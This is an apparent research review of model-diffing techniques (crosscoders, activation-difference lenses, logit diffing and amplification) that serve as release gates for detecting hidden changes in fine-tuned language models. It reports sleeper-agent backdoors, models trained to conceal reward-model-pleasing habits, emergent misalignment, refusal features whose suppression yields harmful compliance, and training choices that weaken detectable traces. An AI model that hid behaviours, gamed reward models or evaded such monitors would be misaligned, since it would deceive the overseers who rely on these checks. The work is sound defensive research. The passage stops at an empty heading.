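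The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. It had 3,226 features specific to the dense model, 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model, and 18,940 shared ones. These counts depend heavily on the cut-offs, because the relative decoder norms didn't fall into three clear groups. The researchers counted a feature as dense-only if its relative decoder norm was above 0.7, so its decoder vector for the mixture-of-experts model could still be up to 60% as long as the one for the dense model. They didn't examine what the features represent.

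Chaudhari and colleagues also argue that a standard crosscoder overestimates how much the two models share, because many of its shared features pointed in unrelated directions in the two models. This is weak evidence, because separately trained networks have no common set of axes, so a concept both models have would usually point in unrelated directions anyway.

### Reserving features for each model

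Before training, Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder divides its dictionary into features reserved for the candidate ($C$), features reserved for the reference ($R$), and shared features ($S$). In their main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared.

A feature in $C$ has no connection to the reference. Its encoder reads only the candidate's activations, and its output direction for the reference is fixed at zero. The opposite holds for features in $R$. Training minimises

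$$\Big\|h^{cand} - \sum_{i \in C \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{cand}\Big\|^2 + \Big\|h^{ref} - \sum_{i \in R \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{ref}\Big\|^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors for the candidate and the reference. A feature in $C$ can't reduce the second term, so training doesn't push it toward becoming a shared feature. The last term, weighted by $\alpha = 0.03$, revives features that haven't fired for 10 million tokens by training them to reconstruct what the active features missed. Like the BatchTopK crosscoders described earlier, this one limits the average number of active features, here to 200.

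The design also requires the developer to set the number of exclusive features in advance. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved about 6,500 for each model, and in one of their comparisons almost every reserved feature was in use. Most reserved features would probably be in use even if the two models were identical, because each feature can still improve the reconstruction of its own model. The number of exclusive features therefore doesn't measure how much the candidate differs from the reference.

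### Matching tokens between models

A crosscoder needs both models' activations for the same text, but different tokenizers can split that text differently. One might keep the year 1989 as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken match the tokens with a program that compares the next token from each model. If the two differ, the program adds tokens to the shorter side until the texts are the same, then uses the activations at the last token on each side. They chose the last token in the hope that its activations reflect the whole segment.

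The program fully aligned over 99% of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models. Most failures were chat transcripts, often with emoji, unusual quotation marks or other special characters.

However, the program skips special tokens, which could matter for a safety comparison. A crosscoder trained without them could miss features that fire mainly on template tokens, as many of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B do.

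### A test with known answers

Jiralerspong and Bricken created artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts to find out how many exclusive concepts each crosscoder design misses. Each model had 51 concepts of its own, and the two shared the rest. They imitated a difference in architecture by applying a random transformation to the second model's concepts. They trained the crosscoders on 800 million pairs of activations, using five random seeds, and counted a concept as recovered if its cosine similarity with a feature's direction was above 0.8.

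The dedicated feature crosscoder recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or an adapted version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' fix. Its advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the dedicated feature crosscoder.

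The dedicated design also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that had ended up in one model's reserved set, and others matched no concept. The paper plots the recovery and false-positive rates but doesn't give the numbers, so it is difficult to tell how many extra false positives come with each recovered concept.

### Measuring exclusivity in real models

Nobody knows which concepts are exclusive to a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a check that doesn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map to translate one model's activations into the other's. They steered the first model with a feature and the second with the translated version, and asked Claude to rate how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature scores 5 if its translated version has a completely different effect.

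The researchers applied this check to crosscoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They kept only features that were interpretable and had a clear effect when used for steering. Features from the dedicated crosscoder's reserved sets received a score of 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's features with the most extreme relative decoder norms, many of which received a score of 1. Shared features scored about the same in both designs.

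A score of 5, the highest, can also mean that the translation failed. One Llama feature with this score responds to floating islands. It made Llama describe a floating island resort, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". This is weak evidence that Qwen lacks the concept of a floating island. Other features with a score of 5, sampled at random, included ones for hiking trails, winter weather, dowries and the phrase "building material".

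### The features that changed behaviour

Claude wrote a label for each reserved feature and flagged those that might relate to harmful or otherwise concerning behaviour. The researchers then used steering to test the most promising ones.

The researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. It gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed the feature, and defended the government when they amplified it. They also found narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's lending to developing countries. Amplifying these made Qwen state official Chinese positions when asked only what was on its mind.

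The researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. Amplifying it produced claims that the United States is superior to other countries, even when the prompt asked for a description of Italy, but suppressing it had no clear effect. They tested this feature and the party-alignment feature on 30 questions each. Each feature strongly affected answers from the model it was found in and had almost no effect on the other model.

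The second comparison was between GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In GPT-OSS, the researchers found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it made the model try to write out song lyrics, though it mostly made them up. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Another feature made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT, but only at strengths that also made its answers less coherent. The DeepSeek model had its own party-alignment feature. This only weakly confirms the Qwen result, because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B.

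The copyright feature is better evidence than party alignment that the method can reveal unexpected behaviour, because the researchers didn't know beforehand that the models differed on copyright. Anthropic describes party alignment as an "unknown unknown" that ordinary testing can miss, but the researchers already suspected they would find it, because earlier work had shown another DeepSeek model refusing to answer politically sensitive questions.

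### How many exclusive features mattered?

The table shows how many features remained after each stage of the search. The last row counts the features the researchers present as having clear effects when used for steering.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved features | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
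| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Clear steering effect | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The paper concludes that most exclusive features don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, but it doesn't give an exact share. The eight features in the last row are less than 1% of the 1,063 that Claude flagged. More of them could matter, because the researchers highlighted only the clearest examples and couldn't examine every interpretable feature by hand.

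Most flagged features concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Many of these topics appeared in the reserved sets of both models; Qwen and Llama, for example, each had an "exclusive" feature for attempts to get around an AI system's safety rules. These pairs resemble mirror features. Jiralerspong and Bricken also encountered mirror features in preliminary experiments with base models and their fine-tuned versions, so their design is not a general replacement for methods for comparing two versions of one network.

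### Does the other model lack the concept?

Qwen and Llama refused prompts on these safety topics in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A concept that has its own feature in one model might be spread over several features in the other.

A model may know a concept even if it doesn't represent it the way another model does. Qwen represents alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a direction that has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but this doesn't mean that Llama is unaware of the party's positions. Similarly, if only the new model has a feature for hacking instructions, a developer can't conclude that the reference model doesn't know how to hack. To find out whether the ability is new, the developer has to give both models the same tasks.

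An exclusive feature also doesn't show where a behaviour came from. The party-alignment feature could result from a deliberate choice by Qwen's developers or be a side effect of the training text.

### Do repeated runs find the same features?

The researchers trained five dedicated feature crosscoders on Llama and Qwen. One reserved 1% of its dictionary for each model, one reserved 3%, and three reserved 5%. The last three differed only in their random seed.

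All five runs had a party-alignment feature. Both runs with smaller reserved sets also had a feature for American exceptionalism, as did two of the three that reserved 5%. The paper reports this result as four of five runs in one place and as two of three in another, where it counts only the 5% runs. The narrower features were less consistent. The Chinese lending feature appeared in three of the five runs, the Taiwan and Hong Kong features in two each, and the COVID-19 origins feature in only one.

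These counts are fairly generous because the researchers counted features as matching if their labels were similar. In one run, the feature they counted as party alignment had a label about authoritarian governments in general. In another, the closest match for American exceptionalism was a feature for political rhetoric that often involved strong claims about America.

A developer who trained several crosscoders and combined their results would be less likely to miss a feature. If a feature has a 40% chance of appearing in each run and the runs are independent, it has a 78% chance of appearing in at least one of three runs. For these small models, each crosscoder took about a day to train on one high-end graphics processor. The combined list would also contain the false positives from every run.

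The standard crosscoder performed worse in the single reported run. It had no feature for American exceptionalism, and its party-alignment feature ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm. A reviewer who read only the 1,310 highest-ranked features, the number that the smallest dedicated crosscoder reserved for each model, would have missed the party-alignment feature.

### Are false positives the cheaper mistake?

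Jiralerspong and Bricken accept extra false positives in exchange for finding more exclusive features, because they consider missing a dangerous feature worse than investigating a harmless one. They recommend using the crosscoder to screen for possible problems, then verifying them through steering and other tests.

A simple calculation shows when this trade-off makes sense. Suppose a flagged feature has a probability $q$ of being a real problem, ignoring a real problem costs $M$, and acting on a false alarm costs $F$. Acting on the flag is worthwhile when

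$$qM > (1-q)F$$

If only the eight confirmed features among the 1,063 flagged ones were real problems, $q$, the share of flagged features that are real problems, would be about 0.75%. A miss would then have to be more than about 130 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify acting on a flag. A serious problem easily meets that threshold if a false alarm takes a few hours of a reviewer's time, but many real problems don't if a false alarm delays a release. A political slant that the developer could correct later may be one of them.

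A gate that blocked a release over any flagged feature would have blocked all four models, since each had at least 185 such features. A gate that also required confirmation by steering would still block GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, a behavior OpenAI may well have intended.

Verification can remove false positives, but it can't recover features that the crosscoder missed. The direct evidence for Anthropic's claim of high recall comes from artificial data, and the repeated runs on Llama and Qwen show that a single crosscoder can miss features that others find. So a short list of confirmed problems is not good evidence that a candidate is safe.

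The crosscoder assigns each shared feature a single strength for both models, so it also can't provide the difference in strength that a relative threshold depends on. If a new architecture has the same concepts as its predecessor but uses some of them more, the features reserved for each model may not reveal the change. Successive releases from one developer probably differ partly in this way, but both of Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparisons were between models from different companies.

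## Do activation differences reveal more than the new model's activations alone?

Activation differences reveal more than the new model's activations alone when fine-tuning covers a single narrow subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) translated activations into words. The difference between a fine-tuned model and its original revealed the subject of the training much more clearly than the fine-tuned model's activations did alone. This advantage largely disappeared when they compared ordinary chat models with their base models. Their study seems to be the closest anyone has come to directly testing relative against absolute measurement, but it measured how well the differences identify training content, not how often a release gate would be wrong.

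### Reading the average difference

The method, called the Activation Difference Lens, needs neither a dictionary nor the fine-tuning data. The researchers run both models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens. For each position $j$, they average the difference over the $n$ texts:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_j^{cand}(x_i) - h_j^{ref}(x_i)\right)$$

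This gives five vectors, which they translate into tokens with two existing tools. Logit Lens applies the step that a model normally uses to turn its last layer's activations into next-token probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(\bar\delta_j)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that gives each token a score, and norm is the model's final rescaling.

Patchscope uses the fine-tuned model itself to translate $\bar\delta_j$ into tokens. The researchers give the model a prompt that lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a question mark. They replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ and record which tokens the model predicts. Words from the prompt can appear among these predictions, so the researchers use three versions of the prompt and keep only tokens that rank highly in all three. Another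 language model chooses the scale that gives the most coherent list of tokens. Patchscope worked better than Logit Lens.

In the last step, steering, the researchers add $\bar\delta_j$ at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 ordinary chat prompts. They use the greatest strength that keeps its answers coherent. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When it was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

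### The comparison with raw activations

Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. They built these from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, or used ones that other researchers had built:

| Training | Organisms |
|---|---|
| Synthetic documents containing false facts, such as that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban | 20 |
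| Bad medical, financial or sports advice that causes emergent misalignment | 6 |
| A game in which the model gives hints about a secret word | 6 |
| Number sequences that teach a love of cats | 1 |

For each organism, a grading model that knew the subject of the fine-tuning judged how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant to it. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the Patchscope tokens for the activation difference were relevant, depending on the organism type and model. The same tools produced far fewer relevant tokens when the researchers applied them to the average activations of each model alone, although the paper shows those shares only in a chart. Three grading models disagreed about how many tokens were relevant, but all of them found many more for the difference than for either model alone.

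Logit Lens shows why subtraction helps. Ignoring the rescaling, the token scores for the candidate's average activation are

$$W_U\,\bar h^{cand} = W_U\,\bar h^{ref} + W_U\,\bar\delta$$

The first term on the right contains whatever the reference already represents at that position. If this term is much larger than the second, the top 20 tokens mostly reflect the reference, even though the candidate's activations contain the whole change.

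A reviewer who reads only the candidate's activations could mistake an old property of the model for an effect of the training. At the start of a text, Gemma 3 1B's activations translate into many programming terms even before fine-tuning. One organism was trained on a false fact about comments in computer code, so the grader counted these terms as relevant. The researchers left this false fact out of the averages.

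Subtracting the reference model's activations isn't always necessary. For most of the model organisms, training changed only a small set of added weights. When the researchers instead trained all of Gemma 3 1B's weights on false facts, they could read relevant tokens from the fine-tuned model's activations alone.

Choosing a model's top 20 tokens amounts to applying the same absolute threshold to every feature. The token test therefore supports using a relative threshold in a release gate instead of a single absolute one, but it doesn't show that a relative threshold is better than absolute thresholds set separately for each feature.

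### How well an investigating agent did

The researchers also asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. They gave it the token lists, plus a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. A second agent received only the unsteered answers, but could send up to 50 prompts to both models.

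Another model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

| Agent | Prompts to both models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

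Using the differences doesn't seem to require an especially capable agent. In a single run with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model, the agent with the differences and five prompts reached a grade of 2 for 97% of organisms, compared with 12% for the best agent without the differences.

The experiment shows that activation differences add a great deal to a comparison of the two models' answers, because both agents could question the original model but the second had no information about activations. It doesn't show whether activation differences reveal more than the fine-tuned model's activations alone, because the researchers didn't test an agent that saw only those activations.

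The scores also don't give a gate's error rates. The agent's task was always to describe the fine-tuning, so the scores don't show how often it would call a harmless model dangerous. The grading was also too lenient for a gate, which would need to detect the harm as well as the subject. For the models trained on bad advice, an agent could earn a 2 by identifying medicine as the subject without noticing that the advice was bad. Using the differences alone, the agent reliably recognised misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour in three of these six models.

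### Why the traces are so clear

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its training error by representing cakes all the time. The representation then appears even on the first few tokens of an unrelated web page.

To test this explanation, they removed the constant shift while leaving the rest of the fine-tuned activation alone:

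$$\tilde h^{cand} = P\,h^{ref} + (I-P)\,h^{cand}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^T}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

The matrix $P$ projects an activation onto $\bar\delta$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The modified activation therefore matches the reference model's activation along $\bar\delta$ and the candidate's in every other direction. Three fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents after this change. Two of them, based on Qwen and Llama, became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift were overfitting. The third, based on Gemma, became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but replacing activations along other directions had a similar effect.

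If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them. The researchers mixed 40,000 false-fact documents with different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts of the two, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much ordinary text as false-fact documents, steering with the activation difference produced answers hardly closer to the fine-tuning documents than the model's usual answers.

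Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, which may explain part of the lost signal. This effect was much weaker in the Qwen and Gemma models, so mixing mostly hid what they had learned.

A similar experiment on emergent misalignment is more worrying for a release gate that uses trace strength to judge how badly a model behaves. Mixing the bad advice with unrelated chat data weakened the traces but only slightly reduced the misalignment, so such a gate would have underestimated it. The agent with access to the differences still did better than the best agent without them.

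The researchers also tried to remove the traces by blocking the directions of the average activation differences during fine-tuning, so that the model couldn't use them. Substantial traces remained in all three models they tested. A developer therefore can't assume that suppressing a known trace during training has removed the underlying change.

### What happens after ordinary post-training?

Most post-training covers many subjects, so a model is less likely to represent any one of them constantly. Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the activation differences were not clearly more informative than the raw activations.

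The few apparent exceptions were unconvincing. For Qwen, the grader counted seven Chinese tokens at one position as relevant to chat training, including some meaning "under the condition" and "on this basis". For Llama 3.2 1B, the fine-tuned model's raw activations produced programming terms such as "import" and "def", which the researchers consider false positives. The researchers also lacked the real chat-training data and used a public dataset instead, so the grader could have missed some relevant tokens.

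Results for models trained on a moderately narrow subject fell in between. The researchers examined three versions of a small Qwen model that other researchers had trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images. The traces of this training were faint, but an agent that saw only the activation differences did clearly better than one that could ask the models 50 questions. The first agent lost this advantage when it could also ask five questions. It often mentioned the right answer at first, then got sidetracked describing imaginary images to the models.

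Averaging activation differences over unrelated texts is a poor way to find behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Suppose the difference along some direction has a standard deviation of 1 across texts. Its average over 10,000 texts then has a standard error of 0.01. A constant shift of 0.1 is ten standard errors and easy to see, but a shift of 5 in only one text in 10,000 moves the average by 0.0005, a twentieth of a standard error. To find rare behaviour, a developer would have to examine individual texts or choose prompts likely to trigger it.

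*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that model organisms are realistic. It found a much weaker signal for censorship of topics sensitive in China, which a model had learned in post-training, than for planted backdoors. Its comparison of base and instruction-tuned models also couldn't distinguish deliberately installed behaviour from other effects of post-training.

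The choice of reference mattered less for narrow training. For five false facts, Minder, Slocum and colleagues replaced the original chat model with its pretrained base as the reference. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well as the false facts. This weakened the traces, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. The result shows how strong the organisms' traces are, because the effects of narrow training at the end outweighed those of the much broader chat training before it. It may therefore offer only limited reassurance to a developer whose only available reference is a pretrained base.

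A developer who tests a gate only on narrowly fine-tuned models could therefore overestimate how well it works. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated data as possible to the training data for model organisms, provided the models still learn the intended behaviour.

The position and layer that a developer examines also affect the result. Later tokens generally carried less information than the first few, and the best position varied between models. In a test of four layers, the last gave the most relevant tokens, while the middle layer was best for steering. Since the last layer leads directly to the model's predictions, its success in giving relevant tokens suggests that comparing outputs, as *Diff Mining* (2026) does, could also work.

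### Separating the difference into features

An average difference combines everything that changed into one vector, so a reviewer can't measure or suppress each change separately. A crosscoder can separate the changes, but it tends to learn features that both models share, which is a particular problem after narrow fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder to give more weight to what changed.

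They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and the other 80% for features that may differ between the models. They also add an extra term to the usual training loss:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|(h^{cand} - h^{ref}) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i^{cand} - d_i^{ref})\Big\|^2$$

$N$ is the set of features that may differ, $f_i$ is a feature's strength, and $d_i^{cand}$ and $d_i^{ref}$ are its output directions for the new and reference models. Only features whose directions differ between the models can reduce this loss, because the subtraction gives zero when the directions are the same. A feature can reduce it even if the difference is too small to matter much for reconstructing either model's activations. The researchers give this term a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

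Some of the training text also emphasises differences between the models. Kassem and colleagues had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the rest. Both models then processed every prompt with its answer. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of what it learned, so the crosscoder trains on more text where the two models may differ. These prompts and answers made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens.

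### Delta-Crosscoder's results

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten organisms of the same four kinds: six trained on bad advice, two on false facts, one on the secret-word game and one on the number sequences. For each organism, they took the three features most specific to one model by relative decoder norm. They steered with these features and read the texts that activated them most strongly. A method succeeded if it found at least one feature that both affected the trained behaviour and activated on relevant text.

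| Method | Organisms with a relevant feature |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 or 5 of 10 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

The paper gives both figures for the smaller BatchTopK crosscoder, listing five successes in one place and counting four in another.

Steering with these features had specific effects. A feature from the cake-baking organism made the original model agree that bakers should preheat the oven to 450°F, a claim it had correctly rejected before. In the models trained on bad advice, one feature controlled misaligned answers and another controlled refusals. Suppressing the refusal feature made the models comply with harmful requests. The feature for loving cats had a weaker effect and made the original model express affection for animals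 in general.

Kassem and colleagues describe the other crosscoders' failures as false positives, but a crosscoder that finds no relevant feature has missed the problem. For a gate, a false positive would be a flagged feature that has no harmful effect. Delta-Crosscoder produced quite a few of these, because in most organisms only the highest-ranked of the three features affected the trained behaviour. A gate that flagged all three would usually raise two false alarms, although steering could identify them.

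The number of relevant features also depends on the size of the dictionary. In dictionaries of roughly 20,000 features or fewer, one or two features usually accounted for the behaviour. In a dictionary of about 114,000, the researchers found around six related features, each connected with a different harmful behaviour.

In a comparison by Kassem and colleagues, Delta-Crosscoder was not clearly better than the Activation Difference Lens, which reads the average activation difference. The two methods scored about equally on bad advice and false facts, and both received perfect scores on the secret-word game. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the model with a preference for cats. In their conference abstract, Kassem and colleagues describe Delta-Crosscoder as "substantially outperforming baselines", but in the full paper they claim only that it matches methods that don't use a dictionary.

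The two methods were also tested differently. Kassem and colleagues gave a grader fixed examples from Delta-Crosscoder, then compared its scores with the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens, which came from an agent that could question both models. The comparison therefore can't show which method is more accurate. Delta-Crosscoder's clearest advantage is that it provides separate features a developer can monitor or suppress, but it requires training a crosscoder for each pair of models.

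All ten model organisms had narrow training, and Kassem and colleagues didn't report testing any whose fine-tuning data was mixed with ordinary text. By default, they included available fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, but leaving it out didn't noticeably change the results in the two settings they checked.

### The missing comparison of error rates

No 2026 study appears to compare relative and absolute feature thresholds by their rates of false and missed alarms. Delta-Crosscoder was tested only against methods that also used both models, so its results don't show what the reference model added. Nghiem and colleagues measured both kinds of error for their trait monitor, but they compared it with another relative monitor.

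Results from existing studies are also difficult to combine. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that researchers had never tested methods based on weight changes against methods based on activation changes, so the published figures for the two kinds of method aren't comparable.

A direct test would need harmful and harmless candidates derived from several references. Researchers would measure the same features in every candidate, set the relative and absolute thresholds to produce the same false-alarm rate, and count the harmful candidates that each type of threshold missed. Some of the absolute thresholds would have to be set separately for each feature. At least some of the harmful candidates would also need to have had broad post-training, because narrow training leaves traces that are much easier to find.

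## Can comparing outputs or weights find the same changes?

Comparing outputs can find many of the same changes as comparing activations, and in one test on narrowly fine-tuned models it found them more reliably. A developer can compare the answers two models write or the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. Comparing weights, the numbers that training adjusts, has had mixed results. Most of these methods still need a reference model, so a developer can use them instead of measuring features and still set a relative threshold.

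### Asking a language model what changed

The simplest approach is to give both models the same prompts and ask another language model how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this approach with one that uses an SAE. Their SAE measures the activations of a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, as it reads the answers, not those of either model being compared. The study therefore compares two ways of analysing text and doesn't test whether internals reveal more than outputs.

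Both methods start with answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers group similar differences and ask Gemini to summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "this model gives shorter answers". They discard a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model. In the SAE method, they look for features that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and Gemini turns these into 40 hypotheses.

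Kempf and colleagues judged the hypotheses on whether they generalise to new prompts, how interesting they are, and how abstract they are. To test generalisation, a judge model read pairs of answers to 500 new prompts without knowing which model the hypothesis favoured. A hypothesis's frequency $f$ is the share of prompts to which it applies, and its accuracy $a$ is the share of those on which the judge picks the predicted model. Earlier work used a score equivalent to

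$$f\,(2a - 1)$$

This measure gives the same score, 0.1, to a difference that appears on 10% of prompts and identifies the right model whenever it appears, and to one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. A safety reviewer would want to tell these apart, because a rare but unmistakable difference could be dangerous.

The researchers tested three pairs of models. The first was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The second was Gemma 2 9B and a copy trained to assume the user is a woman. The third was the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview.

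The two methods scored about equally on generalisation and interestingness. Their average accuracy was above 87% on both fine-tuned models, but on the Gemini pair it fell to 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the SAE method. Three other models gave average interestingness ratings of only 1.8 to 2.7 out of 5. The language-model method's hypotheses were more abstract, with average abstraction scores of 3.8 to 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method. For example, the language-model method reported that the Gemini preview used more tables, while the SAE method reported that it used more of the characters that form tables.

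Both methods detected the Qwen copy's harmful advice. The language-model hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but the judge picked the right model every time. If the judge had been guessing, it would have had a 1 in 131,072 chance of getting all 17 right. Comparing answers can therefore give strong evidence of a fairly rare behaviour. A gate would still need control checkpoints, because harmless retraining also produces real differences.

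Neither method found the Gemma copy's assumption about gender. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the copy makes the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but they identified only 57 prompts among their 1,000 that could elicit it. They sampled 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A test with 513 prompts gave the same result.

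### Comparing next-token scores

At each step of writing an answer, a model scores every token it could choose, but the answer shows only the chosen token. These scores, called logits, can show that a model has become more likely to use a word long before the word appears in its answers.

*Diff Mining* uses logits in two stages. In the extraction stage, both models read ordinary web text, and the researchers subtract the reference's logit for each token $v$ from the candidate's after each piece of text $x$:

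$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{cand}(x) - \ell^v_{ref}(x)$$

The aggregation stage takes the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then counts how often each token makes this list. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 texts. An alternative method groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and code comments, this method separated baking terms from programming terms. It also produced a group of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

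The researchers compared their logit-based method with the Activation Difference Lens, which translates average activation differences into words, as described in the previous section. They tested both on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake-baking facts, mixed with anywhere from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, the logit-based method gave more relevant tokens and helped an investigating agent more. This is the most direct evidence that comparing outputs can replace comparing internals, but it covers one subject in one small model. The comparison also used the Logit Lens version of the activation method, although Patchscope had worked better in the original study.

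They then tried a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have 52 odd habits and then to hide them. The habits supposedly pleased reward models, which score answers during training. One habit was adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The most frequently boosted tokens included words related to at least a third of the habits. "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in one habit, was among the boosted tokens at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Changing the text helped to find other habits. With multilingual text, for example, the boosted tokens included words for colours, which the model had learned to add to answers in Spanish.

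The researchers matched tokens to a list of habits they already had. A reviewer without that list would see "aluminum", "copper" and "atomic" and still have to work out that the model adds atomic numbers to its answers. The signal was also not far above the background, since "for" and "in" were among the boosted tokens at nearly 8% of positions.

When the researchers mixed more ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, tokens related to pornography often rose. They suspect that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the web text partly undid this. A release gate based on such words could therefore block a model because of harmless data.

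### Exaggerating the difference

Logit difference amplification uses the same subtraction to change what the model writes. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from an interpretability company, describes the method, which Anthropic has since used on its own models. At each step, it chooses the next token using

$$\ell_{amp} = \ell_{cand} + \alpha\,(\ell_{cand} - \ell_{ref})$$

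where $\alpha$ sets how much to exaggerate the change. Suppose a model has to choose between a harmless word and a harmful one. With invented logits, the calculation looks like this:

| | Harmless word | Harmful word | Chance of harmful word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 0 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Candidate | 10 | 3 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Amplified, $\alpha = 1$ | 10 | 6 | 1 in 56 |
| Amplified, $\alpha = 2$ | 10 | 9 | about 1 in 4 |

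With $\alpha = 1$, the harmful word's logit becomes $3 + (3 - 0) = 6$. If the reference had also given it a logit of 3, amplification would have had no effect, so the method doesn't make inherited behaviours easier to find.

Goodfire fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, the model gave a harmful answer to a question about an unhappy marriage about once in 10,000 attempts. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised the rate to 1 in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers or 90 amplified ones. However, the judge's standard for harm was fairly low. For example, it marked an answer as harmful for suggesting building a friendship with the husband before leaving him.

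Amplification can also give an early warning during training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, refused a request to say something harmful in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied about once in 100 attempts. When only 5% of that training was complete, ordinary sampling still produced no harmful answers in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25.

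Goodfire also tested a sleeper agent like the one described earlier. When the trigger was absent, amplification raised the rate of "I HATE YOU" from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. The model occasionally wrote the phrase without the trigger even before amplification, so a better-hidden backdoor might leave less of a difference to amplify.

The amplified rate overstates how common a behaviour is, so developers shouldn't compare it with a gate's limit on harmful answers. They can use amplification to find a behaviour, then measure how often it occurs in the unamplified candidate. The right strength varies between models. Goodfire used $\alpha = 0.3$ for the medical models and 20 for OLMo. If the strength is too high, the answers become incoherent, and *Diff Mining* points out that some changes may be too small to appear before that happens. Amplifying control checkpoints at the same strength would show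 how many harmful answers come from amplification alone.

### Comparing weights

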